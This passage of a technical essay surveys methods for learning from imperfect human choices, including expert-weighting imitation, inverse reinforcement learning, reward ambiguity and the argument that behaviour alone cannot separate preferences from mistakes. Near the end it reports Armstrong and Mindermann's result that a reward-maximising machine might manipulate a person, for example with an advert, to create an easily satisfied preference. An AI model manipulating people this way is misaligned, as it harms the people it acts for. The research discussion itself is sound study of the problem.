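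They derive a condition for two experts, a and b. In situation s, let g_a(s) and g_b(s) be the shares of the recorded decisions that come from each, and let d(s) be a's expected reward minus b's. The copy earns an average of the two rewards, weighted by these shares. Beating b and beating a therefore require, respectively,

$$\mathbb{E}[g_a d]>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[-g_b d]>0$$

where the expectation is over the situations in which we test the copy. Adding the two gives their result:

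$$\mathbb{E}[(g_a-g_b)\,d]>0$$

The left side resembles a covariance. It is large when each expert contributes more in the situations where that expert is better. A positive value is necessary but not sufficient, since two numbers can have a positive sum when one of them is negative. Because the shares add up to one, g_a equals half of 1 + (g_a − g_b), and g_b equals half of 1 − (g_a − g_b). Substituting these into the two separate inequalities gives the full condition:

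$$\mathbb{E}[(g_a-g_b)\,d]>\big|\,\mathbb{E}[d]\,\big|$$

So the term has to exceed the gap between the experts' average rewards. Suppose the test has equal numbers of law and cryptography questions. The lawyer earns 10 on law and 6 on cryptography, an average of 8. The cryptographer earns 10 on cryptography and 9 on law, an average of 9.5, so the gap is 1.5.

| Share of each topic's records written by its specialist | Covariance-like term | Copy's average reward | Compared with the cryptographer's 9.5 |
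|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 8.75 | Worse |
| 60% | 0.5 | 9.0 | Worse |
| 80% | 1.5 | 9.5 | Equal |
| 90% | 2.0 | 9.75 | Better |

At 60%, each expert already writes more about their own subject and the term is positive, but the copy still does worse than the cryptographer. She is good at both topics, so the lawyer's poor cryptography hurts the copy more than his writing on law helps it.

Selection doesn't require independent errors. If most people believe a myth about cryptography but rarely write about the subject, specialists can supply most of the writing on it.

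Abreu and colleagues tested selection by dividing their invented world into 5,000 topics and giving each expert some topics to know well. Even when each expert knew only 1% of all the facts, a model trained on enough experts became almost perfectly accurate. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more closely to the topics they knew, but even in the least selective setting, an expert was five times as likely to mention a given fact from a topic it knew completely as one from a topic it knew nothing about. People who argue online about subjects they don't understand may be less selective.

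### Answers that nobody gave

Voting and selection can only choose among actions that people already take. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. Generalisation, the third mode in Abreu and colleagues' taxonomy, concerns questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know who wrote a film, and another might know which award that writer received. A model that learned both facts could name the award the film's writer won.

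The training loss doesn't require a model to combine facts this way, since the model could memorise the answer to every two-step question in its data. Abreu and colleagues argue that combining facts becomes the simpler strategy once there would be more answers to memorise than single facts, plus some fixed amount for learning to combine them. A learner that prefers simple explanations would then switch to combining facts. Krueger's argument about unlimited planning relies on the same kind of preference.

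In their experiment, the experts made no errors and each knew one topic. The researchers trained a billion-parameter language model on the experts' single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's knowledge. The model correctly answered 34% of the questions that required facts from two experts. Guessing the most common answer of the right type would score about 20%. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score to 37%, and letting the model name the intermediate entity before answering raised it to over 60%. Naming the entity makes the task easier because each step is then a fact that some expert knows.

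The 80,000 examples outnumbered the roughly 54,500 single facts, so the model should have succeeded according to the simplicity argument, unless combining facts is very hard to learn. The model still failed on about two thirds of the questions when it had to answer directly. So generalisation is possible, but it was much less reliable here than denoising or selection.

### Estimating who is skilled

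A plain vote ignores who made each decision. If the record includes names, a model can try to work out who is skilled and rely on them more. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduced a method that does this without knowing anybody's skill in advance. It assumes that person i behaves as follows:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal A|}$$

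Here π* is the optimal policy, |𝒜| is the number of actions, and ρᵢ(s) is the person's expertise in situation s. A person with expertise 1 follows the optimal policy, and a person with expertise 0 picks at random. The method estimates the policy and all the expertise levels together by maximum likelihood.

In their small worked example, the optimal policy in one situation takes three actions with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. One demonstrator follows it exactly, and the other, who is much less skilled there, takes the same actions with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. Plain imitation averages the two and gets 60%, 20% and 20%. The new method fits the data better by giving the second demonstrator an expertise of about 14%, and it recovers the optimal policy.

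However, the demonstrators' choices in this one situation would look exactly the same if the optimal policy always took the first action and the demonstrators had expertise of 70% and 10%. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the method can recover the optimal policy uniquely under three main assumptions: errors are uniformly random, every demonstrator visits every situation, and the method is given the skills each situation requires. The situations must also overlap enough in the skills they use that a person's expertise in some determines their expertise in others. In practice the method has to learn the skill requirements from data, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

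The method still did well in several tests. In one simulation, each of three demonstrators was expert at one task and almost random at two others. The method scored 0.70 on average, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.10 for plain imitation. When all three demonstrators were good at everything, it scored 0.89 and they scored 0.94. Another test used data from people steering a robot arm to place a nut on a rod. Across seven mixtures of good and bad operators, the method succeeded 66% of the time on average, compared with 62% for a standard imitator with memory.

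In situation 2, the assumption of uniform errors would lead the method to give the most weight to the most biased people. Somebody who chooses B 90% of the time looks like an 80% expert whose optimal action is B, while somebody who chooses it 55% of the time looks like a 10% expert.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) allows for bias by inferring a reward function that all demonstrators share and each demonstrator's personal distortion of it. In a simulated moon-landing task with careless and biased demonstrators, this method scored 1.34 times as much as the best demonstrator, while the 2022 method scored 0.84 times as much.

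The method comes with no guarantee of finding the true reward, because other rewards can fit the data equally well. If everybody overvalues B by the same amount, the data look the same as if B were really worth that much more and nobody were biased. In grid-world simulations, the method improved on standard inverse reinforcement learning by 30% on average. However, the simulations drew each person's distortions from a distribution centred on zero, which favoured the method because the biases tended to cancel across people.

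Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, assume that each person's record mixes decisions from one optimal policy and one suboptimal policy, in proportions that differ from person to person. The suboptimal policy can be anything, including a consistent bias, but everyone must share it. Their method learns to guess who made each decision and uses the differences between people to separate the two policies.

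Suppose the 70% and 30% in the running example are averages over two people. One chooses A 79% of the time in situation 1 and 50% in situation 2. The other chooses A 61% of the time in situation 1 and 10% in situation 2. A vote would still pick B in situation 2. But the first person chooses A more often than the second in both situations, so the method can group the A choices together as one policy. It could therefore overcome a wrong majority, provided that some people are less wrong than others.

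However, the method doesn't identify which of the two policies is the good one, so it sometimes rates the best demonstrators worst. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to check a few of the labels, and reverse all the labels if most of the checked ones are wrong. They checked five labels in their main experiments and found that checking one worked about as well.

Their method then goes beyond imitation by training a policy in a simulator, where the reward for each action is the estimated probability that it is optimal. In one test with a simulated four-legged robot, only about 10% of the data came from a well-trained controller. The rest came from an early stage of that controller's training, which matches the assumption of a single shared suboptimal policy. The method scored 5,932, compared with 1,473 for plain imitation. Pan and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the optimal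 policy if the estimates are exact, the learned policy stays within the situations and actions that the data cover, and no policy can score higher by repeating a few highly rated actions.

In situation 2, a single correct label marking A as better would raise the reward from 6 to 10, if people differ in the way the method assumes. But whoever supplies the label has to know that A is better, and someone with the same bias as the demonstrators would probably choose B.

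## Inferring what people want by fitting a reward to their choices

Inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for the reward function that makes a person's recorded choices most likely. If it finds the right one, optimising that reward removes the person's errors without anyone having to label them. But the fit depends on a model of how the person chooses, and if that model is wrong, an error can look like a preference.

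### Fitting the reward

Most researchers use the softmax choice model. For a one-off decision, it needs only the value of each option. In a sequence, those values also depend on the person's later choices, which will be noisy too. The soft Bellman equation takes account of this:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=T\ln\sum_a \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/T\big)$$

Here r(s,a) is the immediate reward, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and V(s) is the "soft value" of state s. Q and V depend on each other, so a computer starts with a guess and applies the two formulas in turn until the values settle. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that they settle on the same answer whatever the starting guess, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The softmax formula then converts Q into a probability for each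 action.

Researchers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features. For a taxi driver choosing a route, the features might be minutes of driving, miles of motorway and number of turns, and the weights say how much each one matters to the driver. To fit the weights, the researcher guesses some, solves the soft Bellman equation, and works out how much of each feature the driver's trips should contain. If we leave out discounting, the slope of the log-likelihood L with respect to the weight θₖ is essentially

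$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k}=\frac{1}{T}\Big(\text{observed total of feature }k-\text{predicted total of feature }k\Big)$$

If the recorded trips contain 40 miles of motorway and the model predicts 30, raising the weight on motorways makes those trips more likely under the model. The fit is complete when the predicted and recorded totals match.

The formula is exact when every action has only one possible outcome. Otherwise the observed totals include luck, such as the extra miles of a driver who met a diversion. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that the likelihood then contains a correction for this luck, which averages out with unlimited data. In a finite sample, matching the totals and maximising the likelihood can give different answers. Matching the totals is easier because the problem is convex, so the computer can't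 get stuck on a false solution.

The method works on a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe an early model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh that correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in held-out data. Google Maps later fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and its route recommendations improved by 16–24%.

Researchers fit preference comparisons by the same logic. In a comparison, a person sees two options, such as two answers from a chatbot, and says which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, gives the probability that she prefers x to y as

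$$\Pr(x \succ y)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(r(x)-r(y))/T\big)}$$

This is the softmax formula for two options. If people prefer x to y in 70% of comparisons, maximum likelihood gives x a reward 0.85T higher than y's, whether x is the better answer or only the more flattering one.

### Hidden reasons or deliberate variety

Economists and machine-learning researchers derived these equations separately, from different explanations of why people's choices vary. In the economists' dynamic discrete choice model, the person makes no mistakes but sees rewards that the observer can't. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, she sees no more than the observer does but receives a bonus for being unpredictable, equal to T times the entropy of her choices.

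Kang proves that the two models are equivalent. If the hidden rewards average zero and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale T, the highest total of value and hidden reward averages T ln Σ exp(Q/T), and each option has the highest total with its softmax probability. In the other model, there are no hidden rewards, and the person chooses her probabilities to maximise her average value plus the entropy bonus. The best choice is again the softmax probabilities, and the maximum is again T ln Σ exp(Q/T). Both models therefore have the same V, which leads to the same Q and the same behaviour in every state, so we cannot use any record of states and actions to distinguish them.

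Neither model includes mistakes. In situation 1 of the running example, the person picks B only by mistake and earns 8.8 on average. But values of 10 and 6 and a temperature of 4.7 give a soft value of about 11.7, which includes 2.9 that she never receives. Economists would attribute the extra 2.9 to hidden rewards, since in their model she picks B only when B is better that day. In the maximum-entropy model, it is the bonus for variety.

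This makes no difference to the fit for a one-off decision, but it can matter in a sequence. A state that offers two identical options has a soft value T ln 2 higher than a state that offers one, or about 3.3 higher when the temperature T is 4.7. The model therefore predicts that people will go out of their way to reach it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the maximum-entropy model can even make a worse action more likely than a better one. They suggest this might be realistic, because somebody who sometimes misses connections may well take a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several changes.

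Rawat and Rust point to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning as an alternative. It applies the softmax formula to the ordinary optimal values and treats the variation in people's choices as error, without assuming that people expect a future bonus from it.

### One reward or two

In situation 1 of the running example, the person chooses A 70% of the time. The softmax model predicts this percentage when A is worth T × ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85T, more than B. In situation 2 she chooses A 30% of the time, so the fitted gap is −0.85T. A researcher who fits a reward to each situation separately and then maximises it gets the same policy as always taking her most frequent action.

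The researcher could also assume that A and B are worth the same in both situations and fit one reward to all the data. If situation 1 supplies three quarters of the decisions, the person chooses A 60% of the time overall. A fit that starts from a reward gap of zero predicts 50%. The slope is positive there, so the gap rises until it reaches 0.41T, where the prediction is 60%.

| How the researcher fits the reward | Fitted value of A minus B | Optimised choice | Average reward | Person's average |
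|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 alone | +0.85T | A | 10 | 8.8 |
| Situation 2 alone | −0.85T | B | 6 | 7.2 |
| Shared, three quarters from situation 1 | +0.41T | A in both | 10 | 8.4 |
| Shared, three quarters from situation 2 | −0.41T | B in both | 6 | 7.6 |

Fitting one reward to both situations lets her good choices in situation 1 correct her bias in situation 2, which imitation could not do. But when most of her choices are biased, the bias carries over to situation 1.

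Her choices alone cannot establish that the rewards are the same in both situations. She could have made the same choices if B were worth 10 and A worth 6 in situation 2. In that case, with three quarters of the data from situation 1, the shared fit would earn 9.0 on average, and separate fits would earn 10.

### What unlimited data leave open

Now suppose that the choice model is correct and the record is unlimited. The researcher still can't work out the whole reward function. The softmax formula gives

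$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)=T\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}$$

so the choices reveal only differences in value. Rewards of 10 and 6 produce the same choices as rewards of 104 and 100. If the temperature is also unknown, a gap of 4 at a temperature of 4.7 looks the same as a gap of 1 at a temperature of 1.2. None of this affects which action is best.

Sequences leave more freedom. A reward function has one number for each action in each state, while the observed percentages, which must add up to 100%, supply one fewer. One number per state therefore remains free. Given any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, the following reward fits the choices exactly as well as the original:

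$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')$$

This change is called potential shaping. Each step subtracts the discounted potential of the next state, and the next step adds it back, so along any path only the potential of the starting state remains. The value of every action in state s therefore rises by Φ(s), which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Kang adds that two rewards that depend only on the state and the action produce the same softmax policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping.

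The logarithm of the person's policy, multiplied by T, is a reward that always fits perfectly. In situation 1, it gives A a reward of −0.36T and B a reward of −1.20T, which differ by 0.85T as required. Under this reward every state has a soft value of zero, so future rewards don't affect a softmax planner's choices, and it picks each action with the same probability as the person. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that fitting rewards of this form is the same problem as maximum-likelihood imitation. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore gets its advantage over imitation from restricting the reward, for example to a few features or to the same values in both situations.

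The remaining ambiguity in the reward is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that if the person really follows the softmax or maximum-entropy model, every reward that fits her choices ranks all possible policies in the same order. Choices reveal less about preferences when the person never makes mistakes. If she always picks A out of three options, her choices show that A is best for her, but not which of B and C she prefers. If the model is right, someone who occasionally picks B or C by mistake will more often pick the one she values more.

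### When the environment changes

Two rewards that fit a person's choices equally well can lead to very different behaviour if the consequences of actions change. Suppose a woman can stay at home or walk to a café, where she can have coffee or leave without it. The discount factor is 0.9. The second reward below is derived from the first by potential shaping, with a potential of −10 for the café and zero everywhere else.

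| Action | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Set off for the café | −1 | 8 |
| Have coffee | 10 | 0 |
| Leave without coffee | 0 | −10 |

If she has coffee when she arrives, setting off is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 under the first reward and 8 + 0.9 × 0 = 8 under the second. At the café, coffee is worth 10 more than leaving under both, so no record of her visits could distinguish the two rewards.

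Suppose a flood then closes the bridge, so anyone who sets off ends up back at home. Under the first reward, setting off gives −1 and achieves nothing, so the optimal policy is to stay at home. Under the second, each attempt gives +8, so the optimal policy is to keep setting off forever.

Even a slight change in the transition probabilities can matter if the reward also depends on the action's outcome. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, and a person's choices show that it is worth 4 on average. The rewards could be 1,000 for the first outcome and −992 for the second, or the reverse, since both average 4. If the probability of the first outcome rises to 51%, the action is worth about 24 under the first set of rewards and −16 under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the transitions, however small, can lead to errors as large as their measure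 allows.

Economists often solve the problem with an anchor action, which is an action in each state whose reward they already know. In the café example, knowing that leaving without coffee is worth 0 rules out the second reward. Kang shows how anchors settle the rest. If the anchor action a₀ has a reward of zero, then

$$V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_0)\,V(s')-T\ln\pi(a_0\mid s)$$

The only unknown is V, which the researcher can solve for by repeated substitution before working out Q and then r. At a temperature of 2, for example, the woman would leave without coffee on about 0.67% of her visits. Leaving is worth 0 and leads to nothing further, so being in the café is worth −2 × ln 0.0067, or about 10. If she left less often, the alternatives would have to be worth more.

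Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that doesn't limit the preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair, because setting the anchor to zero never prevents the model from fitting her behaviour, but it can make the model's predictions wrong. If leaving without coffee really has a reward of −10, perhaps because she finds it humiliating, the model will mispredict her response to the flood.

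A correct anchor doesn't correct for a wrong choice model, either. If a researcher knows that B is worth 6 and the temperature is 4.7, the fit gives A its true value of 10 in situation 1 but a value of 2 in situation 2.

Another solution is to watch the same person in a second environment. If the woman stays home during the flood, the second reward must be wrong. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments with sufficiently different transitions determine the reward up to a constant.

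Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is designed to separate the reward from the potential automatically. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which a simulated four-legged "ant" lost the use of two legs. An ant trained by an imitation method failed completely, while one trained on the separated reward learned to crawl. According to Kang, the method removes the ambiguity in theory only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches its exact solution.

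Fitted rewards can also predict how people behave in new conditions. Rawat and Rust mention a field experiment in which a model fitted only to the control group accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour. The ambiguity therefore doesn't mean that a fitted reward will fail in every new environment, but a good fit to past choices is weak evidence that it will succeed.

### Which errors in the choice model matter

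Real people don't follow any of the standard choice models exactly. Rawat and Rust point out that the program AlphaZero beats every human at chess, so people evidently aren't perfect optimisers. They add that researchers have done relatively little to adapt these methods to people with limited rationality. It is therefore important to know how wrong the choice model can be before the fitted reward becomes misleading.

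Skalse and Abate consider a researcher who assumes the softmax model, has unlimited data and lets the reward take any form. The fitted reward has the right optimal policies if the person takes the best action more often than any other in every state, whatever the exact percentages, and no weaker condition is enough. Situation 1 meets this condition, but situation 2 doesn't. In the running example, sharing one reward across the situations can still identify the best action in situation 2, but only because the researcher has added the information that A and B each have the same value in both situations.

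Getting the whole ranking right is much harder, because the researcher's model of how people choose can be wrong only about the temperature. Suppose three options are worth 10, 6 and 0, and a person chooses them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. The fitted reward ranks the first option highest, but it ranks the worthless third option above the second. If the first option sells out, a policy that maximises the fitted reward will choose the third and earn 0 instead of 6.

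With the maximum-entropy model, the ranking is likewise guaranteed to be right only if the model's sole error is the weight on the entropy bonus. If a researcher assumes that people are perfectly optimal, the guarantee holds only when that assumption is exactly true.

Small errors elsewhere in the model can also lead to wrong choices. Suppose a person can have a reward of 89.5 today or 100 next year, and her discount factor is 0.90. Waiting is worth 90 to her, so she prefers it by 0.5. A researcher knows that the later reward is 100 but assumes a discount factor of 0.91, which makes waiting worth 91. To explain the same preference of 0.5, he concludes that today's reward is 90.5. Anyone who later combines this estimate with the correct discount factor will compare 90.5 with 90 and wrongly choose today's reward.

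Skalse and Abate prove that an example of this kind exists for every wrong discount factor, however close it is to the right one, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. The same holds for errors about the transitions. In the worst cases, the fitted reward is almost unrelated to the true one.

These results are less alarming than they sound, because the mistake above loses only 0.5 of reward when the rewards are around 90. It counts as a large error because Skalse and Abate compare the loss with the difference between the best and worst policies, which here is also 0.5. The practical danger depends on how often people choose between large rewards that come at different times and are almost equally good, as they may when deciding how much to save for retirement.

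Skalse and Abate also show that a small error in the observed percentages can reverse the fitted reward. If somebody chooses A over B 50.5% of the time, a sample might easily show 49.5%, and the fit would then favour B. No continuous choice model can rule this out. However, their proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between all their options, and the two accept that such people are probably rare.

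Wrong beliefs are a more common problem. The transitions in the model represent what the person expects her actions to lead to, and most methods assume that her expectations are correct. Rawat and Rust cite research that attributes professional tennis players' suboptimal serves to mistaken beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning. The researchers could reach that conclusion because they assumed that the players wanted to win. If they had instead assumed that the players' beliefs were correct and fitted a reward, they would have inferred that the players preferred to serve in suboptimal directions.

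Fitting a reward to people's choices can also go wrong when they are following long-term plans. In their 2017 essay *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt give the example of a student who studies every night to do well in a test. If the record ends before the test, or the model has a planning horizon of only one evening, the easiest explanation of her behaviour is that she enjoys studying.

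Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do not assume that the person's behaviour is optimal, even with softmax noise, for some reward the model can represent. They show that the fit still converges to the reward whose softmax policy is closest to the person's behaviour in KL divergence. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the fitted policy's excess divergence over this closest policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded sequences. Earlier error bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank only in proportion to 1/√n, so guaranteeing the same accuracy required far more data.

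The shared reward in the running example is one such case, because no single gap between A and B can produce choice rates of 70% in one situation and 30% in the other. If three quarters of the data come from situation 1, the fitted gap converges to 0.41T, and after 1,000 decisions it is usually within 0.13T of that value. If three quarters come from situation 2, the fitted gap converges just as quickly to −0.41T, and optimising the fitted reward always picks the worse action.

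### When preferences change with time

The standard models all assume exponential discounting, with a constant discount factor. Experiments suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, where a reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. The weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Exponential discounting is the only kind under which a person never reverses her preferences merely because time has passed.

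*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. Going home is worth 0 at any point. With k = 1, the three steps have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the full plan is initially worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she would rather go home.

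Her behavior depends on how she deals with the reversal. A "resolute" person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A "naïve" person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A "sophisticated" person foresees that she would go home, so she never buys it. All three have the same rewards and the same discounting.

Suppose the record shows that the naïve person buys a membership and doesn't exercise. If a researcher assumes that the person discounts exponentially and otherwise chooses optimally, the only explanation is that she likes buying memberships.

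Knowing the correct choice model doesn't solve the problem. A second naïve woman might have the same hyperbolic discounting but get a reward of +1 from buying a membership, −1 from exercising, and 0 in the period afterwards. She likes having the membership but gets no benefit from exercise. Buying is worth 1 to both women at the start, and exercising is worth −1 to both once they are in the gym. Their choices therefore match exactly, including how often each chooses the lower-valued option at any given temperature.

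Without discounting, however, the first woman does best by exercising, for a total of 13, and the second does best by buying the membership and going home, for a total of 1. Helping each of them do what is best over the long run means giving them opposite advice.

Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity affects softmax models of resolute, naïve and sophisticated people in nearly every environment where each episode must eventually end. Whatever the true reward is, some other reward produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. The proof requires only that the person and the exponential discounter weight the next step differently relative to the present one.

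The two women might give different answers if asked whether they wished they exercised more. But their gym records don't contain those answers, and a researcher who had the answers would still need to decide whether to trust what the women said or what they did.

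## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

The methods for fitting a reward to choices all start from a model of how people choose, such as softmax. Without such a model, a researcher has to infer both what a person wants and how well she pursues it from the same behaviour. Even unlimited data can't separate the two, because any behaviour fits any goal if the person makes certain mistakes in pursuing it. The researcher therefore has to add an assumption about what counts as a mistake.

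### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy p(R). The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. A researcher who observes a policy π looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as they can by assuming that the researcher already knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every possible situation. Watching the person for longer would therefore add nothing.

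Their first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. One such planner ignores its input and always produces π. If π is the person's policy, this planner fits their behaviour whatever reward function we pair it with.

Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every Friday. He might want money and overestimate his chances. He might understand the odds and enjoy the draw. Or he might hate lotteries and buy tickets out of compulsion. Each explanation combines a reward with a planner, and all three predict a ticket every Friday.

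Observing a person in other environments may not help. In the café example, watching the woman during the flood ruled out one of the two rewards only because we knew how she planned. If she could plan in any way, some way of planning would make that reward fit her behaviour during the flood too.

A machine that has to act for somebody without knowing her reward function can't protect her by being cautious, either. For any reward function R, consider the regret of the machine's policy under R and under its exact opposite, −R. The two have a fixed sum:

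$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)+\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,-R)=\max_{\pi'}V_R^{\pi'}-\min_{\pi'}V_R^{\pi'}$$

V is the expected total reward. The right side is the difference between the best and worst policies under R, which is the most regret any policy could have. At least one of the two regrets on the left must be half of that or more, so whatever the machine does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues. If all we know about A and B is that one is worth 10 and the other 6, a coin flip loses 2 per decision on average, and every other policy risks losing more.

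### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The bound allows for every possible reward function, which nobody does in practice. Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by preferring simpler explanations, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as the simplest pair that fits the behaviour.

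| Reward function | Planner | What it implies about the man |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Always produces the observed policy | He wants nothing and buys tickets anyway |
| 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | He wants to do exactly what he does |
| −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | He wants to avoid everything he does and always fails |

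All three absurd pairs predict his behaviour perfectly, and they are also short. Each contains only the policy and a few extra instructions, such as "give one point for whatever the policy does". No pair that fits his behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself, because running the pair's planner on its reward produces the policy.

The length of those instructions depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation of the man's behaviour is the single character 0 and every other explanation takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a "reasonable" language, in which the few operations they use add only a small amount to a program's length. Ordinary languages seem to qualify, because picking the best action from a list takes only a short loop, but there is no agreed general definition of "reasonable".

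They also show that every sensible pair has an opposite. Suppose the man wants money and overestimates his chances. Now replace him with a man who wants to lose money, but whose planner reverses the sign of whatever he wants before planning in the same overconfident way. The two reversals cancel, so he still buys a ticket:

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

The second description is only slightly longer than the first, but a machine that acted on it would try to make him poor.

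| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward fits any policy under some planner | Proved |
| Some reward gives any policy at least half of the largest possible regret | Proved |
| The three absurd pairs fit the policy | Proved |
| The three absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit | Proved for a "reasonable" language |
| The opposite of a sensible pair is about as simple as the original | Proved for a "reasonable" language |
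| A sensible pair is clearly more complex than the simplest ones | Argued, not proved |

The argument for the last step is that a sensible pair has to specify how large each bias is. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for various goods changed after they thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would need to include how much of each price was due to the digits, but the policy records only the price the person would pay.

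Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about how to separate preferences from mistakes. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and a person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions. If the separation depends on who makes it, it must contain information that the policy doesn't.

Much depends on this unproved step. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability. If the two minus signs add ten bits, the sensible pair would be about 1,000 times as probable as its opposite, so Occam's razor might work quite well against the opposite pair. It fails against the three absurd pairs only if the sensible pair is many bits longer than those three.

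Whether the sensible pair is longer may depend on how people's minds work. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour already had one part that stored her goals and another that pursued them, the pair would add little to that program beyond a note of where to divide it. But if her behaviour came from many interacting processes with no such boundary, the pair would also need a long description of the division.

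Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the result largely still holds if the measure also counts a program's running time. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner doesn't help, because each absurd pair has a trivial reward or a trivial planner. Requiring the reward and planner to be equally complex would exclude all three absurd pairs, but a pair that used the first in some situations and the second in the rest could still meet the requirement.

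In Bayesian terms, the probability of the observed policy given a reward function is

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_p P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

and nobody can calculate it without P(p), a prior belief about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann call the beliefs that fill this gap normative assumptions, and they compare their result to David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what is can establish what ought to be.

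The choice of assumption matters especially when a machine can influence the behaviour it learns from. Suppose a website shows a woman a manipulative advert and she buys the product. She may have wanted it, or the advert may have overridden her judgement, and her purchase fits both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine maximising her expected reward might manipulate her even if it assigned the first explanation a very low probability, provided the new "preference" was easy enough to satisfy.

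### One assumption in the running example

In situation 2, the person chooses A 30% of the time. If we measure values in units of the temperature T and add a bias towards B to the softmax model, her choices tell us only that

$$\ln\frac{0.3}{0.7}=-0.85=(\text{value of A}-\text{value of B})-(\text{bias towards B})$$

Any value gap fits if we adjust the bias to match. The same is true in situation 1, where the left side is +0.85. Suppose we also know that A and B are each worth the same in both situations:

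| Value of A minus B | Bias in situation 1 | Bias in situation 2 | Policy for situation 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.85 | None | 1.69 towards B | Always A | 10 |
| 0 | 0.85 towards A | 0.85 towards B | Either, such as a coin flip | 8 |
| −0.85 | 1.69 towards A | None | Always B | 6 |

Every row predicts choice rates of exactly 70% and 30%, and so does every value gap between those listed. If we assume that situation 1 is free of bias, only the first row remains. This assumption gives us the value gap, the size of the bias in situation 2 and the best action there. Taking that action raises her reward in situation 2 from 7.2 to 10.

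The assumption is correct by stipulation, but her choices can't show this. Assuming that situation 2 is free of bias would explain the data equally well and would lead us to choose B everywhere. A researcher who prefers the first assumption must have some other reason, such as knowing that she was rested in situation 1 and drunk in situation 2, and believing that people choose better when sober.

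### Treating choices as preferences

Economists traditionally make a much stronger assumption, that people choose what they prefer. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson introduced the idea of "revealed preference" in 1938 to tell from a consumer's purchases whether a price change had made her better off. If she buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much.

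This assumption is partly testable. Suppose pears cost £2 each and apples £1 each, and a woman buys four pears for £8 when four apples would have cost £4. The next week the prices are reversed, and she buys four apples for £8 when four pears would have cost £4. Her choices imply that each basket is strictly better than the other, so no stable preference for more fruit over less can explain both purchases.

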